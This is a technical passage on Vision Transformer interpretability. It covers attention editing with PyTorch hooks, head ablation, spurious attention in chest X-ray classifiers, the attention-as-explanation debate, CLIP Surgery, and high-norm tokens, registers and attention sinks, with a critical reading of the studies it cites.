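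HiLRP's largest lead over Grad-CAM is on EfficientViT-B2, a model with linear attention, where HiLRP scored 0.97 and Grad-CAM scored 0.55. Grad-CAM did worse there than random guessing, since a random point would land in the object's box about 61% of the time. Several other methods also did well, including SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image and scored 0.92. The gap therefore reflects Grad-CAM's poor performance on this model more than an advantage unique to HiLRP.

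The HiLRP paper also compares maps with Shapley values, which measure how much adding an image segment changes the model's output, averaged over many random orders of adding segments. This comparison is stronger evidence than the pointing score because Shapley values depend on the model's output. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.417 for HiLRP and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. The test used only 50 images, and this was the only model on which the gap between the two methods was large enough to rule out chance. On Swin-T, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.528 for HiLRP and 0.515 for Grad-CAM.

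The HiLRP paper attributes the failure to a missing feature map, arguing that Grad-CAM needs a final grid of features and that linear attention leaves none. The separate benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which shares most of its authors with HiLRP, contradicts this. In it, Nishankar and colleagues checked the tensor and found a final map of 7 by 7 positions, the same size as in Swin and PVT-v2. They argue instead that linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image, which makes the positions too similar for Grad-CAM to find the object. Over 20 images, feature strength varied across positions about half as much as in Swin (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56).

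The first explanation cannot be literally true, because the 7 by 7 map exists and Grad-CAM produced a score from it. The second fits the measurements but rests on a correlation between two models that differ in many other ways. Flat features would explain a vague map more easily than one that peaks in the wrong place.

The choice of layer could also matter. In timm, Swin averages its final map over positions and applies one linear layer, so Grad-CAM is essentially the original class activation map. EfficientViT applies another convolution and a nonlinear function to its 7 by 7 map before averaging, and Grad-CAM has to approximate these extra steps. Running Grad-CAM on the output of that last convolution would test whether the choice of layer explains the misplaced peaks. If the peaks moved onto the object, linear attention would not be the main cause.

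## Changing attention inside a running model

The methods so far read values from a model without changing its computation. Changing the attention and rerunning the model shows directly, through the class scores, whether the prediction depended on what changed. This can be done with hooks that return new values, or with monkey patching, which replaces a method of a loaded model at run time without editing the library.

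### Returning new values from a hook

In timm, with fused attention off, `attn_drop` passes on the attention weights, so a forward hook there can return different ones. This hook removes token `j` from every row and rescales what is left:

```python
def drop_token(j):
    def hook(module, args, weights):
        w = weights.clone()
        w[..., j] = 0
        return w / w.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
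    return hook

handle = model.blocks[11].attn.attn_drop.register_forward_hook(drop_token(100))
edited = model(image)
handle.remove()
```

Without `clone()`, the hook would overwrite the softmax output. PyTorch uses that output in the backward pass, so computing gradients would raise an error.

A forward hook also receives the module's inputs, but PyTorch warns that editing them there comes too late, because `forward` has already run. Changing inputs takes a pre-hook. A useful place for one is `attn.proj`, whose input holds the outputs of the twelve heads side by side, 64 numbers each. This pre-hook replaces the output of one head, and it works with fused attention on or off:

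```python
def set_head(h, new):
    cols = slice(64 * h, 64 * (h + 1))
    def pre_hook(module, args):
        x = args[0].clone()
        x[..., cols] = new
        return (x,)
    return pre_hook

# layer 8, head 10 (Python counts from 0)
handle = model.blocks[7].attn.proj.register_forward_pre_hook(set_head(9, 0.0))
```

### Replacing the attention method

No hook can return new attention logits. Timm computes them and applies the softmax with ordinary function calls inside `forward`, and no module runs in between. The general solution is to replace the method itself:

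```python
import types

def patch(attn, edit):
    def forward(self, x, attn_mask=None, is_causal=False):
        assert attn_mask is None and not is_causal
        split = lambda t: t.unflatten(-1, (self.num_heads, -1)).transpose(1, 2)
        q, k, v = map(split, self.qkv(x).chunk(3, dim=-1))
        q, k = self.q_norm(q), self.k_norm(k)
        logits = edit((q * self.scale) @ k.transpose(-2, -1))
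        out = self.attn_drop(logits.softmax(dim=-1)) @ v
        out = self.norm(out.transpose(1, 2).flatten(2))
        return self.proj_drop(self.proj(out))
    attn.forward = types.MethodType(forward, attn)

patch(model.blocks[11].attn, lambda s: s / 2)     # softer attention in layer 12
edited = model(image)
del model.blocks[11].attn.forward                 # back to timm's own method
```

The new method is set on one attention module and overrides the method in timm's class, so deleting it restores the original. The new method has no fused branch that could bypass the edit. The assertion stops the program if a caller passes a mask, which this code would otherwise ignore. A check with `edit=lambda s: s` before any experiment should reproduce the original scores.

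Two simple edits don't need a patch. A hook on `q_norm` that returns `output / 2` halves every logit. Recent timm versions also accept an `attn_mask` and add it to the logits in both branches, so a pre-hook can supply one. The following code blocks patch 100 in every layer:

```python
bias = torch.zeros(197, 197)
bias[:, 100] = float("-inf")

def add_bias(module, args, kwargs):
    return args, {**kwargs, "attn_mask": bias}

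handles = [b.attn.register_forward_pre_hook(add_bias, with_kwargs=True)
           for b in model.blocks]
```

A numeric mask is safer here than a Boolean one because *PyTorch Image Models* changed how it handles Boolean masks in version 1.0.26, according to its release notes.

The Transformers library offers a supported alternative to monkey patching. A user can register a new attention function with `AttentionInterface.register()` and select it by name through `attn_implementation`. Hugging Face warns that the library doesn't create a mask unless the user also registers a mask function under the same name. Without a mask, the model can attend to positions that should be blocked.

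### Masking before the softmax, zeroing after it

Suppose a row has three logits, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The two obvious ways to remove the first token give different results.

| Edit | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 |
| First logit set to −∞ before the softmax | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | 1 |
| First weight set to 0 after the softmax | 0, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.335 |

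If the other two tokens have the same value vector $v$, masking the first token before the softmax gives an output of $v$, while zeroing its weight afterwards gives $0.335v$. The class score may change because the output shrank, even if the first token's content was irrelevant. The next layer normalisation doesn't undo the shrinkage, because the model first adds the output to the residual stream, and a smaller output contributes less to that sum.

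Dividing the zeroed row by its sum gives the same weights as masking the logits, which is why `drop_token` does it. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) also rescales its rows, so that the output doesn't shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Masking is still slightly safer, because if nearly all of a row's weight was on the removed token, the other weights may have rounded to zero, and the division fails.

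A patch masked in only one layer can still affect the model's output through the other layers. If the mask applies only in layer 12, the class token and the other patches have already collected information from the patch in layers 1 to 11. If it applies only in layer 1, they can still collect that information from layer 2 onwards. The two-layer example in the rollout section gives a rough idea of how much information still gets through, using patch 1's rollout value as a proxy for the information that reaches the class token.

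| Layers that mask patch 1 | Rollout value of patch 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.285 |
| Layer 2 only | 0.206 |
| Layer 1 only | 0.050 |
| Both | 0 |

The mask has to cover the patch's whole column in all twelve layers, as in the code above. If it covers only the class token's row, even in every layer, patch 100 can still pass its content to patch 101, which can pass it to the class token. The MLPs and normalisation layers process each token separately, so masking the whole column keeps the patch's content at its own position. The class scores should then match those from a run that deletes the token right after the model adds the position embeddings, which provides an exact test of the code. In a model that averages its patch tokens, the average must also leave out the masked patch. A later section covers how removal tests use such masks.

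### Edits that never run and edits that never stop

If fused attention keeps a hook on `attn_drop` from running, the scores stay exactly the same, which can be mistaken for evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on attention. The scores also stay the same in torchvision if a hook replaces the weights that `nn.MultiheadAttention` returns, because the module has already used the original weights.

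A quick check is to return `weights * float("nan")` from the hook. NaN ("not a number") spreads through every later calculation, so the class scores must become NaN as well. If they are still ordinary numbers, the edit isn't part of the model's computation.

Compiled models cause a similar problem. `torch.compile` converts a model into faster code, and Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, explains that hooks should work if the user registers them before compiling and doesn't change them afterward. By default, PyTorch doesn't check for later changes, so a new hook may do nothing and a removed hook may keep altering the output. Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False` turns on these checks but makes the model somewhat slower. Running experiments on the uncompiled model is simpler.

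Other edits last longer than intended. Assigning a new `forward` to the class instead of to one module changes every model that uses the class, including the copy meant to stay unedited for comparison. If the replacement calls the previous method, rerunning the notebook cell applies the edit a second time. The code that removes the edit belongs in a `finally` block here too. After removal, the model should give its original scores, as long as the runs before the edit and after its removal use the same attention branch.

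### Head ablation and activation patching

Head ablation removes one head's contribution and measures how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an internal value from one image with the corresponding value from another. The `set_head` function can do both, depending on the value of `new`.

| `new` | Experiment | What a changed score supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero ablation | The score depends on the head's output. |
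| the head's average output over many images | mean ablation | The score depends on how the head's output for this image differs from the average. |
| the head's output for another image | activation patching | The head carries part of the difference between the two images that affects the score. |

The value that replaces a head's output matters because later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training, so the score can change merely because their input is unusual. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes mean ablation as a partial remedy.

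They also stress that heads interact. If two heads pass on the same evidence and either is enough, removing one barely changes the score, but removing both may change the prediction. An unchanged score therefore shows that the model can do without the head on that image, but not whether it used the head in the normal run.

For activation patching, let image A have a score of 8 for some class, and let image B, a copy with one detail painted over, have a score of 2. If copying one head's output from A into the run on B raises the score to 5, the head has restored half the difference:

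$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_B}{s_A-s_B}=\frac{5-2}{8-2}=0.5$$

This shows that the head's output is enough to restore half the effect in that setting. Information about the detail may also travel through other parts of the model, and the shares for all heads need not add up to 1.

Both experiments replace a head's whole output, which depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights, so they don't test the head's heat map. A hook on `attn_drop` can test the attention weights alone by inserting another image's weights while keeping the value vectors the same.

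### A head that attends to labels on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays often carry a patient identifier or hospital label in one corner. A classifier that relies on such labels can do well at the hospital that supplied its training images and fail at another. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi searched for the heads responsible by examining all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, using 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection.

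Each head was measured on how widely it spread the class token's attention, how far away the attended patches were, and how much weight the top patch received. Layer 8, head 10 stood out because it gave one patch a weight of 0.346, while the highest for any other head was 0.124. That patch contained part of a corner label. The 0.346 comes from a single X-ray, the first one examined.

For each X-ray, they then divided the head's average attention in the top-left 3 by 3 patches by its average in the central 6 by 6 patches, which represented the lungs. They called an image spurious if this ratio was above 2, as it was for 123 images (62%).

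| Measurement | Spurious images (123) | Other images (77) |
|---|---|---|
| Average corner-to-lung ratio | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| Average attention per corner patch | 0.0164 | 0.0028 |
| Lung attention after filling in the corner, relative to before | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Predictions changed by removing head 10 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Predictions changed by removing three heads | 9.8% | 11.7% |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi report a 75-fold difference in the ratio between the two groups (p < 0.0001), but this is the least informative figure because they used that same ratio to form the groups. The second row is more informative. In the spurious images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention, compared with 4.6% if it had spread evenly. The corner clearly received more than an even share, but well below the 34.6% that the paper at one point attributes to all these images.

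To test what attracted the head, they edited the corner. Painting it flat grey raised attention to the lungs but also to the corner, probably because the grey square stood out. They then filled the corner with texture from the surrounding tissue, which controls for that effect. Corner attention fell in 158 of the 200 images, and lung attention rose mainly in the spurious ones. Together, the results show that the content of the corner affects where the head attends.

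The two edits do not show that the head responds to text. The spurious images had higher local contrast in the corner, and the filling removed that contrast along with the letters. Scrambling the letters while keeping the contrast would separate the two effects. A diagram in the paper labels this step activation patching, but both edits changed pixels rather than activations.

The pattern also appeared in 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection, and in one head each of DeiT-Base (88%) and ViT-Large (80%). Fine-tuning all layers on 200 X-rays barely changed how often it appeared, from 61.5% of images to 62.5%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, but the increase was only two images.

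The ablation used two other models, both publicly available classifiers that their developers had fine-tuned on X-rays. Removing head 10 changed 10 of 200 predictions in the first classifier and one prediction in the second. The spurious images did not differ significantly from the rest in either classifier (p = 0.340 and p = 0.435). Removing two more heads from the first classifier roughly doubled the number of changed predictions, but the difference between the groups was still not significant (p = 0.532).

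Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the label information must be spread redundantly over many components, so that no test based only on outputs can detect it. Redundancy could explain the result, but simpler explanations are also possible. The classifiers may not use the labels at all, or Head 10 may not attend to labels in these two models, since the paper reports its attention only for other models. The researchers chose the two extra heads for their concentrated attention and give no evidence that these heads attend to corners. They also did not remove randomly chosen heads for comparison.

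The test was also weak. Removing head 10 from the first classifier changed only 6 predictions among the spurious images and 4 among the others, so the true rate for spurious images could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points lower to 6 points higher.

The most needed experiment is simply to fill in the corners and see whether an X-ray classifier's *predictions* change. If they change when the label is removed but not when the heads are, redundancy becomes a good explanation. If they don't change, there is no sign that the classifier relies on the label. The model that Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned themselves would suit this test because they confirmed that its head 10 still attends to the corner.

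### The debate over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers working on language models argued over whether attention explains a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied models in which a recurrent network gives each word in a text a vector that depends on the words around it, then passes the vectors to a single attention layer. They argued that if the attention weights explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give different predictions.

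Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For each text, Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but hardly changed the output. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model output 0.01 with both. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that a prediction can have several valid explanations.

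Serrano and Smith instead deleted either the largest attention weight or a random one in each text, then rescaled the rest. Deleting the largest weight usually had more effect, but in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the predicted class. They then deleted weights one after another until the prediction changed. Ranking the weights by gradient often required fewer deletions than ranking them by size, and ranking by weight times gradient was often slightly better still. This supports multiplying attention weights by their gradients, as the class-specific maps described earlier do.

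Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention from its parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text without a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They showed that some of the datasets were poor tests because the models barely needed attention. Fixing all attention weights at the same value lowered the F1 score on AG News only from 0.964 to 0.960.

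They then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, although the attention could not move as far from the original as in the text-by-text search. They also tested each set of attention weights by giving it to a simple network that processes every word on its own and measuring the network's F1 score.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
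|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the original model's predictions depend on those words. The two papers disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that models with quite different attention can make nearly the same predictions. They argue that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

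None of these experiments used images, but part of the argument also holds mathematically for Vision Transformers. The section on hooks showed that a head's output does not determine its attention weights. In ViT-B/16, each row of weights can vary in at least 132 independent directions without affecting the output. For example, if two patches have identical value vectors, swapping their weights would change the heat map but not the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because a trained model might never produce the alternative weights.

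Mixed tokens are also a problem in Vision Transformers, because patch tokens in the later layers have gone through many rounds of mixing. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention explained little because the recurrent network had already mixed the words. In models without that mixing, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Deletion results from text models apply less well to Vision Transformers. The text models had one final attention layer, so its weights controlled everything the classifier received. Editing one head in a Vision Transformer leaves 143 other heads and a residual path around each of them, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence that the edited head's attention was irrelevant. Fixing the weights of a whole layer at 1/197 is a stricter version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's test. Mondal and Jagtap note that people still commonly use attention weights for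 debugging despite this debate. This is reasonable as long as they use the maps only to choose what to test.

### Value-value attention in CLIP

Some researchers change attention to get a cleaner map rather than to test one. Much of this work concerns CLIP, a model that turns an image and a text into vectors and scores how well they match. A simple way to make a heat map for CLIP is to compare each final patch token with the text's vector. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that these maps often highlight the background and leave the object named in the text dark.

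Their remedy, CLIP Surgery, compares value vectors with each other instead of comparing queries with keys:

$$\text{softmax}(s\,VV^\top)\,V$$

Here $s$ is a scale factor. Each token now attends mostly to tokens with similar values, which tend to belong to the same object. Because the formula uses dot products, a token can still attend more to another token with a longer value vector than to itself. Li and colleagues argue that a token is always most similar to itself, which is true of cosine similarity but not of dot products.

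Making this change inside the model would alter its predictions. CLIP Surgery therefore leaves the original computation alone and adds a second path beside it, starting at layer $d$. With $x_i$ for the original tokens and $f$ for value-value attention followed by the usual output projection, the second path is

$$\hat x_{d+1} = x_d + f(x_d),\qquad \hat x_{i+1} = \hat x_i + f(x_i)\quad\text{for } i>d .$$

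Li and colleagues left out the MLPs because MLP outputs matched the correct labels poorly, in some cases worse than a typical wrong label does. They also noticed that an empty text gave nearly the same bright spots as a real label, so they added a step that subtracts features many texts share. As a result, the map for "dog" can depend on which other labels are on the list.

The maps' average overlap with human-drawn outlines rose by between 22.11% and 35.95%, depending on the version of CLIP. An earlier, simpler edit, MaskCLIP, lets each patch in the last layer keep only its own value vector. According to *SCLIP* (2023), which proposes another replacement for the last layer's attention, MaskCLIP's edit raised CLIP's overlap score on the COCO-Stuff dataset from 5.7% to 16.7%. These are good results for outlining objects without further training.

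Li and colleagues say they want to explain the original CLIP, but their map explains the second path, which uses CLIP's weights with different attention and no MLPs. CLIP's own matching score never depends on that path's output, so comparing scores before and after the edit can't reveal a mismatch between the map and the original model. The evidence that MLP outputs match the labels poorly doesn't justify leaving them out of an explanation, because the original model adds those outputs to its tokens and uses the result.

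The method has spread to other models. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies it to the last six layers of an image encoder to show which parts of an image match the vector that a second model computes for a geographic location. Masking can test whether such a map also holds for the unedited encoder. If it does, blocking the highlighted patches in every layer of that encoder should lower its matching score more than blocking the same number of other patches.

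## Bright patches that do not mark the object

Many attention maps contain a few isolated, very bright patches on plain background, such as sky or a bare wall. These patches can make the rest of the map unreadable. If one patch of sky has a weight of 0.30 and each patch on a dog has 0.02, min-max scaling gives the sky patch a brightness of 1 and the dog patches about 0.07.

The model might rely on the sky, or it might use the token at that position for something unrelated to the sky. Most research since 2023 suggests the second explanation, although what the token is used for seems to differ between models.

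### Patches reused for storage

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found such spots in DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, but not in the original DINO. In the largest DINOv2 model, the spots were patch tokens with an unusually large norm, or vector length. Most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them.

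The affected patches closely resembled their four neighbours at the input, so the model could overwrite them and lose little information. To find out what the tokens contained instead, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to make predictions from a single token.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
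| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

They concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise uninformative patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The table supports the claim about storage, but it cannot show that the network itself retrieves the information, because the linear models were trained afterwards.

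The remedy was to train the model with registers, extra learned tokens that the model discards at the end. With four registers, the high norms moved entirely into the registers, and computation increased by less than 2%. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. With DINOv2 features, LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch features, correctly located an object in 55.4% of VOC 2007 images, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP, LOST used the value vectors, which had shown no spots even without registers, and its score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

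### Moving the spots without retraining

Registers require training a model from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, get a similar effect by editing a finished model as it runs. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they found that high-norm tokens appear right after the MLP of layer 6 (counting from 0), and that the class token's strong attention to them follows. Fewer than ten neurons, which are single entries in the MLP's hidden layer, had consistently high activations at these positions. The method has four steps:

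1. Run a set of images and note where a token's length exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2-L).
2. Average every MLP neuron's activation at those positions, in the layers leading up to the point where the long tokens appear.
3. Keep the most active neurons, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2-L. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons.
4. Add a token of zeros to the input. In each run, copy every register neuron's highest activation to that token and set the neuron to zero at all other tokens.

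In timm, hooks that return new values can do the last step. Here `found` lists the register neurons for each layer:

```python
def add_token(module, args, x):
    return torch.cat([x, torch.zeros_like(x[:, :1])], dim=1)

def move(neurons):
    def hook(module, args, act):           # images x tokens x neurons
        act = act.clone()
        peak = act[..., neurons].amax(dim=1)
        act[..., neurons] = 0
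        act[:, -1, neurons] = peak         # the added token comes last
        return act
    return hook

handles = [model.norm_pre.register_forward_hook(add_token)]
handles += [model.blocks[i].mlp.act.register_forward_hook(move(n))
            for i, n in found.items()]
```

The same edit can move the spots to any chosen patches, and Jiang and colleagues arranged them in the shape of a heart. Editing random neurons did not move the spots, even with equally high activations.

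The next table compares the edited models with the originals. Accuracy is for a linear classifier on the model's features, and overlap is between the last layer's attention map and human-drawn outlines.

| Model | Registers | ImageNet accuracy | Map overlap | LOST, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | none | 86.3% | 38.3% | 32.2% |
| DINOv2-L | added at run time | 86.3% | 38.9% | 53.8% |
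| DINOv2-L | trained | 86.7% | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| OpenCLIP | none | 77.4% | 34.7% | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP | added at run time | 77.5% | 40.0% | 30.9% |

The edit removes the spots without reducing accuracy, but it noticeably raises the overlap only for OpenCLIP. A cleaner map does not always score better, even on a localisation test. DINOv2 with trained registers has a clean map and the highest pixel accuracy of the three versions (91.4%, against 87.6% for the other two), but the lowest overlap.

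OpenCLIP uses the tokens behind these spots. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations to another token, the model's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one fixed extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, with no high-norm tokens left. The later layers of this model therefore need something to attend to, but its content can be the same for every image. At least in OpenCLIP, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model retrieves stored information about each image from these tokens.

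Another experiment supports the claim that a patch loses its own content. Writing a wrong label on an object made CLIP misclassify it in 50.5% of cases. Moving the high-norm activations onto the patches that contain the text reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%).

### Which findings held in other models

In March 2026, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al.) tested five claims from the original study on more models. In the table, the letters after a model's name give its size, from S (small) to G (giant). PVT, like Swin, is a hierarchical model, with fewer tokens in each later stage.

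| Original claim | Confirmed in | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | DINOv2-G | DINOv2-L |
| Large models develop high-norm tokens | DINOv2-G, DeiT3-H, OpenCLIP-H and G | small models have them too, including DeiT3-S, OpenCLIP-B, Swin and most sizes of PVT |
| They appear where patches resemble their neighbours | DINOv2-G, DeiT3-M, OpenCLIP-B | DINOv2-S and PVT; only a weak effect in Swin-S |
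| They hold global information and little local information | DINOv2-G, and largely DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B | Swin-S and PVT-b2 |
| Registers remove the spots at no cost in accuracy | DINOv2 | no other model was available with trained registers |

The exception to the first claim may come from where the researchers measured the norms. In DINOv2-L they saw bright spots in the last layer's attention map but no matching high norms at the model's output. However, the last layer attends to the tokens that enter it, and Jiang and colleagues found that the highest norms in DINOv2-L drop in that layer. The bright patches could well have had high norms when the class token attended to them. Measuring the norms one layer earlier would show whether they did.

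The finding about small models refines the earlier result from Darcet and colleagues more than it contradicts it. They had already seen spots in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at size B, and the size limit they reported was for DINOv2.

There is strong evidence that high-norm tokens in ordinary Vision Transformers hold global information. In DINOv2-G, a linear classifier predicted the ImageNet class with 68.3% accuracy from a single high-norm token, compared with 50.0% from an ordinary patch token. The gap was about 10 percentage points in both OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. The loss of local information varies more between models. In OpenCLIP-B, position predictions were exactly right slightly more often for high-norm tokens than for ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), although they were further off on average.

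In PVT-b2, a predictor correctly identified the position of every high-norm token. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to the model's convolutions, which preserve spatial information. They counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm, which is about one token per image in PVT-b2 because its final grid has only 49 cells. A simpler explanation may be that this token is always in the same cell, in which case a predictor could always be right by giving one fixed answer.

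### Does softmax produce the peaks?

Leem and Seo instead blame repeated softmax operations for exaggerating the logits of similar-looking background patches. Their pictures comparing softmax with sigmoid cannot establish this, because they applied the sigmoid after the model had run. The pictures only show how softmax displays logits that were already high. The word "repeated" is also misleading, since each layer applies softmax to newly computed logits rather than to the previous layer's weights.

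The two accounts make different predictions:

| Experiment | Softmax exaggerates similar pixels | The model reuses tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with registers and keep softmax | spots remain | spots leave the image | they leave |
| Move the register neurons' activations and keep the pixels | spots stay in place | spots follow the activations | they follow |
| Compare models that all use softmax | spots in every model | spots depend on training | DINO has none |

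All three results suggest that pixel similarity and softmax are not enough to explain the peaks. None of the experiments used the ViT-Base in which Leem and Seo saw them, so moving activations in that model would be a worthwhile check.

Softmax may still be part of the cause. Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight among the tokens even when it has nothing useful to add. A token that receives much of the attention from many others is called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for one task, in which the model must gather context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, solves the same task without a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that replacing softmax with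 a sigmoid partly relieves the problem in language models. This replacement changes the model's own computation, unlike the sigmoid in Attention-Guided CAM.

The two accounts can therefore be combined. Softmax creates the need for a sink, and training determines which tokens become one. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, found that the need persists when a sink is masked, since another patch took over each time they masked the strongest sink in a CLIP model.

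Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, used 100 photographs to study how the sinks in DINOv2-L arise. The background patches that later became sinks first attended strongly to the class token, putting up to 0.40 of their attention weight on it at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to attend strongly to them around layers 18 to 20. To test for a causal link, Ma and colleagues limited the weight any patch could put on the class token, in every layer.

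| Limit | Norm of sink patches | Norm of other background patches | Class token's attention to sink patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

The steady decline is good evidence that these patches become sinks partly by copying global information from the class token. But when this copying was blocked, their norm was still 2.5 times that of other background patches, so copying cannot be the only cause.

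Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute the bright patches to how the class token collects information. They argue that training on whole-image targets lets the model use background patches as a shortcut. The order of events in DINOv2-L suggests that this happens late, after the patches have changed.

### A robot whose maps never changed

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) reports this problem in a model entered in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots. The model turns images from three cameras into movements. To understand its failures, the team plotted the attention from its action tokens to the image patches.

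In the version carried over from 2025, the same few cells were bright in all three cameras and in every frame. Maps averaged over whole episodes had a correlation of 0.97, and the 12 brightest cells received 31.9% of all attention to the images. Larchenko and colleagues traced this to the position embeddings of the pretrained image encoder, one of which had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. In this model, the location of the spots depended on the grid, not the picture, so neither similar pixels nor redundant patches can explain it.

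The researchers added eight registers per camera, spare tokens in other parts of the model, and a learnable sink in every attention layer. Early in the training run, the bright cells had not changed and the registers were still almost unused. They then moved the sinks by hand, copying the position embeddings of the brightest cells into the registers and giving each of those cells the average embedding of its neighbours. Training recovered within a few hundred steps, and the maps then followed the objects and the robot's grippers.

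The published comparison of the old and new maps is only an illustration, because the old map comes from a task with a radio and the new one from a task with popcorn, the colour scales differ, and there is no new correlation to compare with the 0.97. The model's average score on the 50 tasks from 2025 rose from 0.260 to 0.371, but the team had also trained it for longer and changed many other things. They did not test the registers and sinks separately, and they write that they have evidence of easier debugging but not of a higher success rate.

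The edit changed where the model attends, so the improvement in the maps is more than cosmetic. It is not yet known whether the robot's movements depend on the popcorn bag that its map highlights. Hiding the bag's patches and recording how the planned movement changes would help show whether they do.

### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. A "no-operation" sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. A "broadcast" sink has a value vector of normal length and adds nearly the same update to many tokens. In DINOv2-G, no-operation sinks occur mainly in the early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks in the deeper ones. Fesser and colleagues confirmed the difference by setting sinks' value vectors to zero,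 which hardly affected the final patch tokens for no-operation sinks but clearly changed them for broadcast sinks.

A bright spot at a no-operation sink is misleading because the patch contributes almost nothing, so removing the spot makes the map more faithful. Class gradients remove it because an attention weight's gradient is close to zero when the value vector is near zero. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for models that describe images in text, reports negligible gradients at such spots but supports this only with example maps. In Attention-Guided CAM, the gradient could therefore remove these spots without the sigmoid.

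A bright spot at a broadcast sink is partly right, because the class token does depend on that token, but the token no longer describes the image patch at its position. Registers do not remove this dependence. Fesser and colleagues also found both kinds of sink among the registers of DINOv2-G, where a heat map cannot show them because registers have no position in the patch grid.

The map can look clean even when the patches it shows contribute little. Suppose the class token puts 0.80 of its weight on a register and 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 on three patches. After scaling, the first patch has full brightness, just as it would if it had received most of the attention. This matters in practice for large models. Lappe and Giese found that the class token attends mainly to patches in the small and base versions of DINOv2, but relies more on registers in the large and giant versions. In the giant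 version, the balance varied widely, and for some images the class token gave almost no weight to the patches. In their patches-only test, a classifier trained on the normal output performed poorly for the two larger models.

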